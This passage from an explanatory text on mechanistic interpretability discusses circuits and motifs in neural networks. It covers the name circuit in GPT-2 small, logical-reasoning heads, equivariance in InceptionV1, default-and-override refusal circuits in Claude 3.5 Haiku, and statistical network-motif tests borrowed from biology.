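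Olsson and colleagues raised the main alternative themselves, that other kinds of composing heads may form in the same window of training and account for much of the in-context learning in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt later found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads when large models learn a task from examples, which points toward this alternative. Even small models may need more than one mechanism. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds four algorithmic phases in a transformer with two attention layers, each with its own sparse circuit.

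### Tracing a name through GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads of their name circuit into seven classes. A simple method can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. It lists the names, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains.

| Class | Heads | What they do in this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
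| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Move information about "John", the subject, to the final "to" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
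| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Help to supply the name if the name movers are missing |

Processing starts at the second "John". The duplicate-token heads find the first "John" directly. The induction heads find it indirectly, by attending to "went", which the previous-token heads have marked as following "John". Both groups record in the stream that the name has occurred before, and where. The S-inhibition heads, working at the final "to", attend to the second "John" and pick up that information. Their output changes the queries of the name movers so that they attend mostly to "Mary" instead of to both names. The circuit uses all three kinds of composition: K-composition between the previous-token and induction heads, V-composition into the S-inhibition heads, and Q-composition into the name movers.

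What the S-inhibition heads pass on could be the name ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid that place"). Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the positions of the two names inverted the position signal, and using unrelated names removed the name signal. The results fitted a simple sum, with an average error of 7 per cent of the normal score:

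$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The position counts for more than twice as much as the name. With both signals inverted, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". The position seems to be relative, since adding text before the sentence had no effect.

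If the circuit identifies the wrong name by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When they added another "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

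One of the two negative name movers, L10H7, is the copy-suppression head described earlier.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads changed what they did. L10H7, for example, went from reducing support for the right answer to increasing it. The researchers classed eight heads as backups because each was outside the other classes and had an effect of more than 2 per cent, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Before the removal, only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the others, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends mostly to the first "John", and one attends to the second. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to work around missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but they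 didn't test this.

### What later work changed

The circuit's faithfulness figure of 87 per cent covers only the choice between two names, which GPT-2 small gets right 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model predicts the correct next token only 79.7 per cent of the time. Predicting that a name should come next is also part of the task, but the circuit doesn't cover it because the mean ablation leaves that information in place.

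The circuit's faithfulness score is also highly sensitive to how researchers remove the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating whole heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including those that aren't in the circuit's description.

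The list of heads researchers find also depends on the method they use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) counted a head as detected if patching it had an effect at least two standard deviations from the average. Replacing names with other names picked out five heads that help, whichever measure of performance the researchers used. Adding random noise instead picked out between three and six, depending on the measure. L9H9 was the only name mover on any of the lists. Automatic search methods also give different results. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), circuits for this task found by activation patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those found by two faster, gradient-based methods levelled off at 0.6.

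A harder test is whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that a circuit for the same task agreed with the model's errors only 14.2 per cent of the time. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position raised this to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on the cases that the model got right fell by less than one percentage point. A circuit can therefore account for most of a model's correct answers without accounting for most of its errors.

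### Propositional reasoning in larger models

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for an algorithm in four models much larger than GPT-2 small: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A typical prompt is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where the answer is "True" because B is false. The prompts cover 11 rules of logic, and about half need an intermediate result.

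To find out which layers use each part of a prompt, Chen and colleagues ablated the facts, the expression and the question separately at every layer. Removing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the prompt. The facts sometimes remained important in late layers too, more so for harder rules (correlation 0.45).

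They then sorted heads into three roles. Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses, mostly in early layers. Transmission heads gather information within a clause and move it to the clause's last token. Fact-retrieval heads attend from the expression or the question back to the words "True" and "False". Each cell below gives two head counts, first for prompts that start with the facts, then for prompts that start with the expression.

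| Model | Splitting | Transmission | Fact-retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66 / 116 | 129 / 114 | 175 / 167 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87 / 170 | 169 / 142 | 217 / 200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 119 / 139 | 106 / 146 | 98 / 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 / 123 | 99 / 109 | 97 / 75 |

These groups are large, covering 370 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, or about a third, when the facts come first. In both Qwen models, the number of splitting heads nearly doubles when the same facts and expression appear in the other order, a large change for a role that is supposed to be stable. The method may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues first selected heads whose removal hurt performance, then scored each one for all three roles with formulas that used hand-chosen weights, and assigned the role with the highest score. Every selected head therefore gets a label even if none fits, as with the eight cognitive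 functions of Ma and colleagues.

The ablation results are clearest in the Qwen models. For Qwen3-14B with the facts first, Chen and colleagues removed the top heads in each role. The next table shows how much each removal changed the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.

| Heads removed | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
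| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | +0.04 |

The large contrast with random heads is partly a result of how the heads were chosen. The selected heads were picked because removing them does damage, and the random heads came from outside that group. The comparison therefore confirms that the selected heads matter more than the others, but it does not show that the three roles are real. The differences between roles are more informative and suggest that splitting heads matter least.

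In the other two models, the ablations hardly support the roles. Llama's accuracy fell from 60 to about 55 per cent after only eight heads were removed and stayed there as more were removed, whichever role the heads had. Mistral became much worse even when random heads were removed. Chen and colleagues suspect that all four models run the same mechanism and that weaker models implement it less cleanly. They may be right, but a model without these roles might produce the same results. They studied only prompts that a model answered correctly both in the original form and with a fact changed to reverse the answer. About 75 per cent of facts-first prompts met this condition for the Qwen models, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for the other two.

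Chen and colleagues also describe earlier work by Hong and colleagues (2024), who found four families of heads in Mistral-7B on simpler problems involving implications: heads for locating a rule, moving information, processing it and deciding on an answer. The tasks differ, so both schemes may be correct. But if the roles were natural parts of how Mistral reasons, the two lists would probably be more alike.

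### Does a macro-circuit divide into smaller circuits?

If the three levels of scale are real, a macro-circuit should divide into meso-circuits that have the same role elsewhere. The name circuit partly meets this condition, because it seems to contain an induction circuit that also works outside it. On random tokens, L2H2 and L4H11 have the two highest previous-token scores in the model, and L5H5 and L6H9 pass the standard test for induction heads.

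However, the induction heads do a different job in the name circuit. On repeated text, an induction head attends to B and raises the logit of B. In the name circuit, B is "went", which is not the correct answer, and the later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens. Calling a head an induction head correctly predicts where it attends but gives little information about how the rest of the circuit uses its output. The other two heads in the class, L5H8 and L5H9, attend so imprecisely to the expected position that Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy".

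The classes are also poor predictors of how the circuit fails. In the completeness test, the most damaging sets of heads included members of different classes. One set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

Backup heads are a bigger problem for the hierarchy, because their role depends on which other heads are working. A researcher who removed the three name movers and saw a 5 per cent drop could reasonably conclude that these heads were unimportant. Ablation is the main tool for listing a model's parts, but it always damages the model, and the damaged model's parts list differs from the intact model's.

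Even well-understood circuits can contain components that theory does not predict. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained five-layer transformers on a version of induction that takes two lookups instead of one. An automatic search found the four units that theory predicts: a previous-token head, two matching heads and a final readout. In one of the models, it also found three others that fit no standard template. Removing these three reduced the circuit's accuracy from 92 to 59 per cent, so the model had learned more than the textbook algorithm.

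Many circuits share MLP blocks, which also makes the boundaries between circuits less clear. Wang and colleagues left MLPs out of their circuit, but removing the first MLP block made the model prefer the wrong name. Removing any other single block had little effect, while removing all the others together had about the same effect as removing the first. For subject-verb agreement, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* likewise finds that the connection from the input to the first MLP block is essential. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. The MLP block that produces the output belonged to every circuit, as expected, since every prediction has to pass through it. But the circuits for sine, cosine and tangent resembled each other no more than they resembled those for addition or multiplication, so these related functions did not share a recognisable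 sub-circuit for trigonometry.

Some circuits can still be combined deliberately. *CircuitTree* (2026) pruned a speech model that classifies phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, into a separate circuit for each phoneme. It then combined the vowel and consonant circuits into a syllable classifier. This classifier was 64.8 per cent accurate, close to the 66.0 per cent reached by running the circuits independently. The result is good evidence that small circuits can serve as building blocks, but weaker evidence that networks organise themselves this way, because the researchers built the upper level of the hierarchy and the phoneme circuits shared 99.5 per cent of their weight matrices.

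### Extracting the hierarchy automatically

A method that found the levels without researchers specifying what to look for would be more convincing. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, propose one and report results for models from GPT-2 to Llama-70B. They train transcoders, build an attribution graph and group strongly connected features. They then group the groups repeatedly, producing coarser and coarser versions of the graph. A second neural network searches from the coarse levels down to choose the circuit's features. For modular arithmetic, they report a circuit of 49 nodes in GPT-2 small that preserves 97 per cent of the model's performance, and one of 347 nodes in Llama-70B that preserves 82 per cent.

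These numbers are little evidence that the hierarchy is real. Any graph can be grouped and regrouped, and Uddin and colleagues never test whether a group does an identifiable job or keeps that job in another circuit. The method leaves out attention heads, so it could not find an induction circuit. Preserved performance is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's, but the paper doesn't give the full model's accuracy. If GPT-2 small gets few of the sums right, preserving 97 per cent of its accuracy is a weak result. Uddin and colleagues also acknowledge that their validation is partly circular and that the transcoders miss 15 to 20 per cent of the variance in the activations.

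One of their measures suggests the opposite of a clean division into parts. They define modularity as the weight of the connections within groups divided by the weight of the connections between groups, and for language tasks it ranges from 0.55 to 0.78. Taken literally, a value below 1 means the groups are more strongly connected to each other than within themselves.

Researchers often check automatic methods against circuits already worked out by hand, especially the name circuit. This has become risky when the method relies on a language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe the name circuit from memory, including the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the numbers of individual heads. An AI agent that reports the right heads may therefore have remembered them, so a fair test needs an unpublished circuit.

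## Recurring ways of computing

A functional motif is an abstract way of computing that recurs in many circuits. Two circuits can share a motif even if they work on different features and have different numbers of parts. Olah and colleagues borrowed the word "motif" from biology but used it more loosely, for any abstract pattern they kept finding. They named three motifs: equivariance, the merging of separately detected cases, and superposition. They illustrated each with a circuit in InceptionV1.

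### Equivariance

A group of neurons is equivariant if transforming the image has the same effect as rearranging the neurons. Formally, a function $f$ is equivariant under a set of transformations $G$ if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \in G$$

On the left, $g$ transforms the image $x$. On the right, it rearranges the list of activities that $f$ produces.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, apply this to InceptionV1's curve detectors, which come in ten rotated copies. Here $f(x)$ lists the ten neurons' activities at one point in the image. Rotating the image by 36 degrees, a tenth of a turn, shifts each activity to the next neuron, so $(0.9, 0.3, 0, \dots, 0)$ might become $(0, 0.9, 0.3, 0, \dots, 0)$. The equation holds only approximately for the real neurons.

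The weights have the same symmetry. A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. The weights from an early detector with the same orientation form a five-by-five grid in which the positive numbers themselves trace a curve, so the neuron looks for a short piece of curve at each point along its own. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along that line. The next curve detector in the family has the same arrangement, turned to match its own orientation. If $T$ rotates a feature, then

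$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

which means that the weight between two neurons depends only on how their features are related.

Rotation is one of several such transformations. InceptionV1 has circle detectors of many sizes, colour detectors in many hues and, in its middle layers, mirror-image pairs such as dog snouts facing left and right. Olah and colleagues distinguish three types of equivariant circuit:

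| Type | Example | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant to equivariant | Inputs for fine and for smooth texture, which ignore direction, feed high-low frequency detectors | Each detector has the same pattern at a different angle |
| Equivariant to invariant | Detectors for a green-purple boundary, one for each angle, feed a detector for a green centre surrounded by purple | The same pattern, with inputs and outputs swapped |
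| Equivariant to equivariant | Early curve detectors feed later ones | Positive between matching orientations, negative between opposite ones |

The same circuit can have different types for different transformations. A horizontal line detector responds more strongly if the colours above and below the line differ, whatever those colours are. The circuit that feeds it is therefore equivariant-to-equivariant for rotation but equivariant-to-invariant for hue.

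Researchers who sort neurons by eye may see families that aren't there, so Olah and colleagues tested the idea that each family is one feature in many orientations. They trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1, forcing half its neurons to exist in 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. In the layer corresponding to the one with InceptionV1's curve detectors, the model learned counterparts of several large families, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur. This result supports the idea, but it can't show how often such families form on their own, because the design guaranteed the copies. The researchers also didn't tune the model, and its accuracy was very poor.

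Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, found families automatically in the same InceptionV1 layer. The method is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. From the activations for one image, it has to predict the activations for 32 versions of that image: 16 rotations, each with and without a flip. Every feature direction $d_i$ therefore consists of 32 blocks, and rotating or flipping a feature just reorders them. The similarity of two features is

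$$S_{ij} = \max_{g \in G} \cos\big(d_i,\, g \cdot d_j\big)$$

so a pair scores highly if any of the 32 transformations turns one into the other. The clusters largely matched the families that researchers had sorted by hand, and they were easier to tell apart than the clusters from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The method also picked up that a line detector matches itself after half a turn and a curve detector only after a full one. This is better evidence than the sorting by eye, but Gorton chose the transformations in advance and compared features, not the circuits between them.

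Some real families depart from the definition because a rotated copy is missing or one neuron has slightly different connections from the rest. In the Circuits thread, Olah and colleagues call equivariance a motif, but also a structural phenomenon, like branch specialization, because it is widespread in some layers and rare in others.

### Merging separately detected cases

InceptionV1 has to recognise about a hundred kinds of dog, whichever way they face. It does this with two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways run side by side for three layers and inhibit each other at each step, then both excite neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases" and were surprised that training could produce it. A simple alternative would be a neuron that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

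The inhibition makes the result differ from a plain OR. Let $L$ and $R$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place. If every weight has size 1, a simplified version of the circuit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(L - R) + \mathrm{ReLU}(R - L) = |L - R|$$

The response is large when one case clearly holds and zero when the evidence for both is equal, as in an exclusive or (XOR). A jumble of dog parts with no clear direction would get a weak response. The real circuit is less strict, since signals about some parts of the head also reach the later neurons directly.

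The same circuit also shows equivariance. Its two pathways are mirror images, and the final neurons respond the same way to an image and its reflection, so the last step goes from equivariant to invariant. Merging is the broader motif, because the cases it combines need not be transformed copies of each other. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, features for many particular dangers, such as hacking, feed more general features for harmful requests.

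### Superposition as a motif

In the example of superposition, InceptionV1 spreads a car feature over neurons that also detect dogs. The previous layer already has a neuron dedicated to cars, which responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues therefore argue that the features are mixed because this saves neurons, not because the network can't separate them.

A later layer could recover the car by combining the activations of the dog neurons. Suppose a car activates each of $n$ dog neurons with strength $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a later neuron adds up their activations, each with a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A car then produces a total of 1. A dog that activates one of these neurons with strength 1 produces a total of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.1 for a hundred, and a threshold can remove it. But with only four neurons, a dog that activates two of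 them with strength 1 also produces a total of 1, so the later neuron can't distinguish it from a car.

Superposition is a different sort of motif from merging, since it concerns how a layer stores features rather than what the network computes from them. The list of three motifs is also incomplete. It omits the group's first motif, the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialised, which Gabriel Goh found, according to the essay's credits.

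### Six motifs that overlap

The 2025 tutorial that divides circuits into micro, meso and macro also lists motifs. It keeps equivariance and merging (which it calls "union"), leaves out superposition and adds four others.

| Motif | What defines it | What kind of class it is |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The output is roughly proportional to a feature in the input | Elementary operation |
| Inhibition | One feature reduces another through a negative weight | Elementary operation |
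| Union | Any one of several features is enough | Elementary operation |
| Intersection | All the features are needed, such as "capital city" and "in Europe" | Elementary operation |
| Equivariance | The weights keep their pattern when the features are transformed | Symmetry |
| Composition | A later step uses the result of an earlier one | Way of combining parts |

A circuit can belong to more than one of these classes. The dog-head circuit has inhibition between its pathways, mirror symmetry, a union at the end and several layers that each use the previous layer's results, so it fits four of the six. The induction circuit fits at least two, copying and composition. Composition does little to distinguish circuits, because every circuit with more than one step has it.

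The list works better as four separate questions: which operations a circuit performs, whether its weights have a symmetry, how its parts are connected, and how it stores its features (which includes superposition). Each circuit would then have an answer to each question instead of a single class, and two circuits could match on one question but differ on another.

### Patterns reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku

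Researchers found the image-model motifs by reading weights, and they have found a different set in language models by using attribution graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the patterns that recurred in its graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

One recurring motif is parallel mechanisms, which were found for almost every prompt studied. When the model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one path leads from features for Jordan to "basketball", while another leads from the word "sport" to features for naming any sport. In addition problems, one path computes the last digit and another estimates the size of the sum. Paths can also compete, as when one makes the model more likely to refuse a request and another makes it more likely to comply. *Summing Up the Facts*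 (2024) had already described a cooperative version in factual recall, which it named the "additive motif", where several mechanisms that are each insufficient alone add up to the right answer.

Every component in a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so almost any output will have more than one path leading to it. Finding several paths is therefore not informative in itself. It is more informative when the paths perform different computations, as they do when a model adds numbers.

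Another pattern consists of late features that seem to lower the model's confidence. They are active just before a particular token and reduce that token's logit. For example, one feature lowers the logit of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure what these features do or why they are so common. Still, the pattern has unusually broad support, because Gurnee and colleagues found the same odd behaviour in different models (GPT-2 and Pythia) and in a different kind of unit (suppression neurons rather than features).

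The model also stores information at punctuation and line breaks. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Changing these features at the line break altered the last word of the second line, but the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some. Features for harmful requests are also often active at the line break after a user's message.

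Lindsey and colleagues also mention the feedforward loop, in which one feature affects another both directly and through a third, but that is a wiring motif, defined by its connections.

### Defaults and overrides

The most distinctive pattern is the default circuit, which is active in a certain context unless evidence suppresses it. The main example involves questions the model can't answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't know the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. In the graph for this reply, two sets of features activate a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the user-assistant conversation format activate the group directly, whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names also activate it, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

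Features for known people and known answers inhibit both groups. In simplified form, the activity of the "can't answer" features is

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(d + u - v k)$$

where $d$ is the input from the conversation format, $u$ the input from the unfamiliar-name features, $k$ the activity of the known-entity features and $v$ the strength of their inhibition. For Batkin, $k$ is close to zero and $c$ stays positive. For Michael Jordan, $k$ is large, $u$ falls as well, and little or nothing is left of $c$.

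Default-and-override is ordinary inhibition applied to a feature that is on by default. It lets a network respond to the absence of something. A network could hardly learn a detector for every unfamiliar name, but it can treat all names as unknown until a familiar one cancels the default. This default appears to come from the training that turned the model into an assistant. When Lindsey and colleagues removed the conversation format and had the model continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it made up an answer, pickleball.

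The results of interventions mostly fit this account. Activating the known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. Inhibiting them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

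The circuit may also explain one real error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and inhibiting them strongly enough led the model to refuse. If this is right, a familiar name can trigger the override even when the model doesn't know the answer.

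*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) supports parts of this. It used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person or a film. Changing these directions made the model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones.

Results from other models fit less well. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. They compared the logits of tokens that begin an answer with those of tokens that begin a phrase such as "don't know":

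$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \text{answer}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \text{abstain}} z_t(x)$$

The margin $\Delta$ is positive when the model leans towards answering, and on average it was zero or higher for 27 per cent of unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a median of 5 per cent of each model's heads and MLP blocks. Components that promote an answer act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention act later, often too weakly to reverse the outcome. Answering appears to be the default in these models and abstention the override, which is the opposite of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

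The way Nguyen and colleagues label components complicates this comparison. In effect, they count a component as promoting an answer if it raises the margin more for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. A component that lowers the margin for unanswerable questions and has no effect on answerable ones also meets this criterion, and Claude's "can't answer" features behave roughly like that. Some of the components labeled as answer-promoting could therefore be pushing the model to abstain by default.

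*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a clearer counterexample. A direction inside the model perfectly separated invented entities from real ones, yet it lowered the logits of refusal tokens. When asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model was about to repeat the country's name. A prediction read off at layer 25 gave the fragment "Nor" a probability of about 99 per cent. A model can therefore detect that an entity is unfamiliar without using that signal to refuse. Default-and-override is a plausible account of one model, but there is not yet good reason to expect it in other models.

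### Noticing motifs and counting them

Researchers noticed nearly all these motifs by eye, in circuits they had selected for being readable. For their diagrams of curve circuits, Olah and colleagues picked detectors with clean weights and even spacing. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and call their examples a biased sample. They also left out much of each graph as "boring", including features that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics.

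Counting motifs only in readable graphs could give a very inaccurate estimate of how common they are. Suppose a quarter of all graphs are readable, and a motif appears in 80 per cent of those. Its true frequency across all graphs could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if it never occurs in the unreadable graphs, to 95 per cent, if it always does.

Replication helps only in part. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, together with researchers from five organisations, reported in 2025 that attribution graphs for small open models reproduced many of the findings from Claude 3.5 Haiku. But each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds any two numbers. The tool also affects which pattern appears. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, while attribution graphs of the same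 task show something more like a lookup table. A replication that uses the same kind of tool would have the same distortion.

Some of the patterns may not require training. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard statistics of the time, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks, including cases where probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends comparing each finding with a control network, such as one that has random weights, has a single block reset or is only partly trained.

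For motifs, such a comparison would probably separate strong candidates from weak ones. About half the weights in a typical untrained network are negative, so it is full of inhibition by the tutorial's definition, and any network with several layers has composition. Ten neurons whose weights are rotated copies of one another are very unlikely to arise by chance. A proper test would need four counts for each motif:

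1. The number of times it occurs in prompts or neurons drawn at random, under a definition fixed beforehand. Unreadable cases stay in the total. For default-and-override, the definition might require a feature that is active on at least 90 per cent of prompts in some format and receives inhibition from features active on only a few.
2. The number of times the same definition is met in control networks.
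3. The share of occurrences in which an intervention has the predicted effect. Removing the inhibiting features, for example, should bring the default back.
4. The share of the model's output that depends on the motif, since a pattern can be common and still matter little.

Until recently this was impractical, because labelling one attribution graph by hand can take one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features instead, for about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. On 100 questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model found the intermediate step, here Texas, 97 times. However, its labels were too coarse for arithmetic, and the grouping ignores how features influence one another, which a search for motifs would have to include. Patel and colleagues also labelled graphs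 for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had another model rate how interesting each graph was, reviewed ten by hand and presented two. Measuring how common a motif is would have required counting it in all 1,000 graphs.

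## Wiring patterns counted against chance

A wiring motif is a small pattern of connections that occurs more often in a network than in comparable random networks. *Network Motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002), a paper from the biologist Uri Alon's group, introduced this definition. It provides a statistical test, which functional motifs lack. The test ignores what the nodes do, so it works for genes, neurons and the features in an attribution graph.

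### How the test works

1. Draw the system as a graph whose edges have a direction, such as "this gene regulates that one".
2. Count every small pattern. Three connected nodes can form 13 different patterns, and four can form 199.
3. Make random versions of the graph. A common way is to pick two edges, A→B and C→D, swap their ends to get A→D and C→B, and repeat this many times. Every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges. For three-node patterns, Milo and colleagues also kept the number of two-way connections.
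4. Count the patterns again in each random version, often 1,000 of them, and compare:

$$Z = \frac{N_{\text{real}} - \overline{N}_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

$Z$ is the number of standard deviations between the real count and the random average. Milo and colleagues called a pattern a motif if fewer than 1 per cent of the random networks had at least as many copies of it as the real one. The pattern also had to appear in the real network at least four times with entirely separate sets of nodes.

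Their best-known motif is the feedforward loop, in which X affects Z both directly and through Y. The gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* contains 40 of them. *On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences* gives the random average as 7.63 and the standard deviation as 3.05, so

$$Z = \frac{40 - 7.63}{3.05} \approx 10.6$$

The original paper's rounded figures for four networks show how much the result varies:

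| Network | Nodes | Edges | Loops found | Loops in random versions | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | 424 | 519 | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Yeast genes | 685 | 1,052 | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 252 | 509 | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Electronic chip s15850 | 10,383 | 14,240 | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

The worm had more loops than the bacterium, but only about 40 per cent more than expected by chance. In food webs, where an edge runs from predator to prey, loops were rarer than expected by chance.

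Z tends to grow with the size of the network, so comparing networks requires another step. Dividing each pattern's Z by the length of the whole list of Z-scores gives a significance profile:

$$SP_i = \frac{Z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j Z_j^2}}$$

Suppose a network has Z-scores of 12, −4 and 3 for three patterns. Dividing each score by $\sqrt{144+16+9} = 13$ gives the profile (0.92, −0.31, 0.23). A larger network with scores of 36, −12 and 9 has the same profile. *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks* (2004) used such profiles to group networks from unrelated fields. The gene networks of microorganisms fell into one group and neuronal wiring into another. The feedforward loop is a motif in both *E. coli* and the worm, so sharing one motif is weak evidence that two networks are alike.

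The test can also miss patterns that are important but not unusually common, as Milo and colleagues noted. An induction circuit that occurred only once in a model would not count as a wiring motif, even if the model relied on it heavily.

### What the loop does in gene regulation

Each of the loop's three connections can be positive or negative, which gives eight types. A loop is coherent if the direct route from X to Z has the same overall sign as the route through Y, and incoherent otherwise. In the most studied coherent type, all three connections are positive and Z needs both X and Y, as in a logical AND.

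This type can ignore brief signals. *Detection of persistent signals and its relation to coherent feed-forward loops* describes the concentration of Y by

$$\frac{d[Y]}{dt} = \beta\,\theta\big([X^*] > K_{xy}\big) - \alpha\,[Y]$$

Here $X^*$ is the active form of X, and $\theta$ is 1 while its concentration exceeds the threshold $K_{xy}$ and 0 otherwise. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set how fast Y forms and disappears. When a signal activates X, Y builds up gradually towards $\beta/\alpha$. Production of Z starts only when Y passes a threshold of its own, $K_{yz}$, after a delay of

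$$T = \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \frac{1}{1 - \alpha K_{yz}/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1 per minute and the threshold is half of Y's final level, the delay is $10 \ln 2$, or about 7 minutes. A five-minute signal therefore ends before production of Z starts, but a 20-minute signal lasts long enough to start it. When the longer signal ends, X becomes inactive and production of Z stops at once. Milo and colleagues suggested that the worm's loops also filter out brief signals, since many of the neurons at the start of these loops are sensory neurons with noisy input.

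This behaviour depends on the logic at Z as well as the wiring. If either X or Y is enough to activate Z (a logical OR), Z starts immediately but stays on for about 7 minutes after a long signal ends, while Y decays, so the delay comes at the end of the response instead of the start. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* likewise attributes the loop's main behaviours to the difference in delay between the routes and the logic at Z, neither of which a wiring diagram shows.

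It is also uncertain why some types of feed-forward loop are so common. In *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks*, Nandi, Chattopadhyay and Banik (2026) note that the known functions of the two most common types do not explain the frequencies of all eight, and that evolution without selection for a function may contribute. Their measure of how the loop's two routes interact ranks the types in roughly the order found in *E. coli*, but they had to search for parameters that reproduced the order in yeast.

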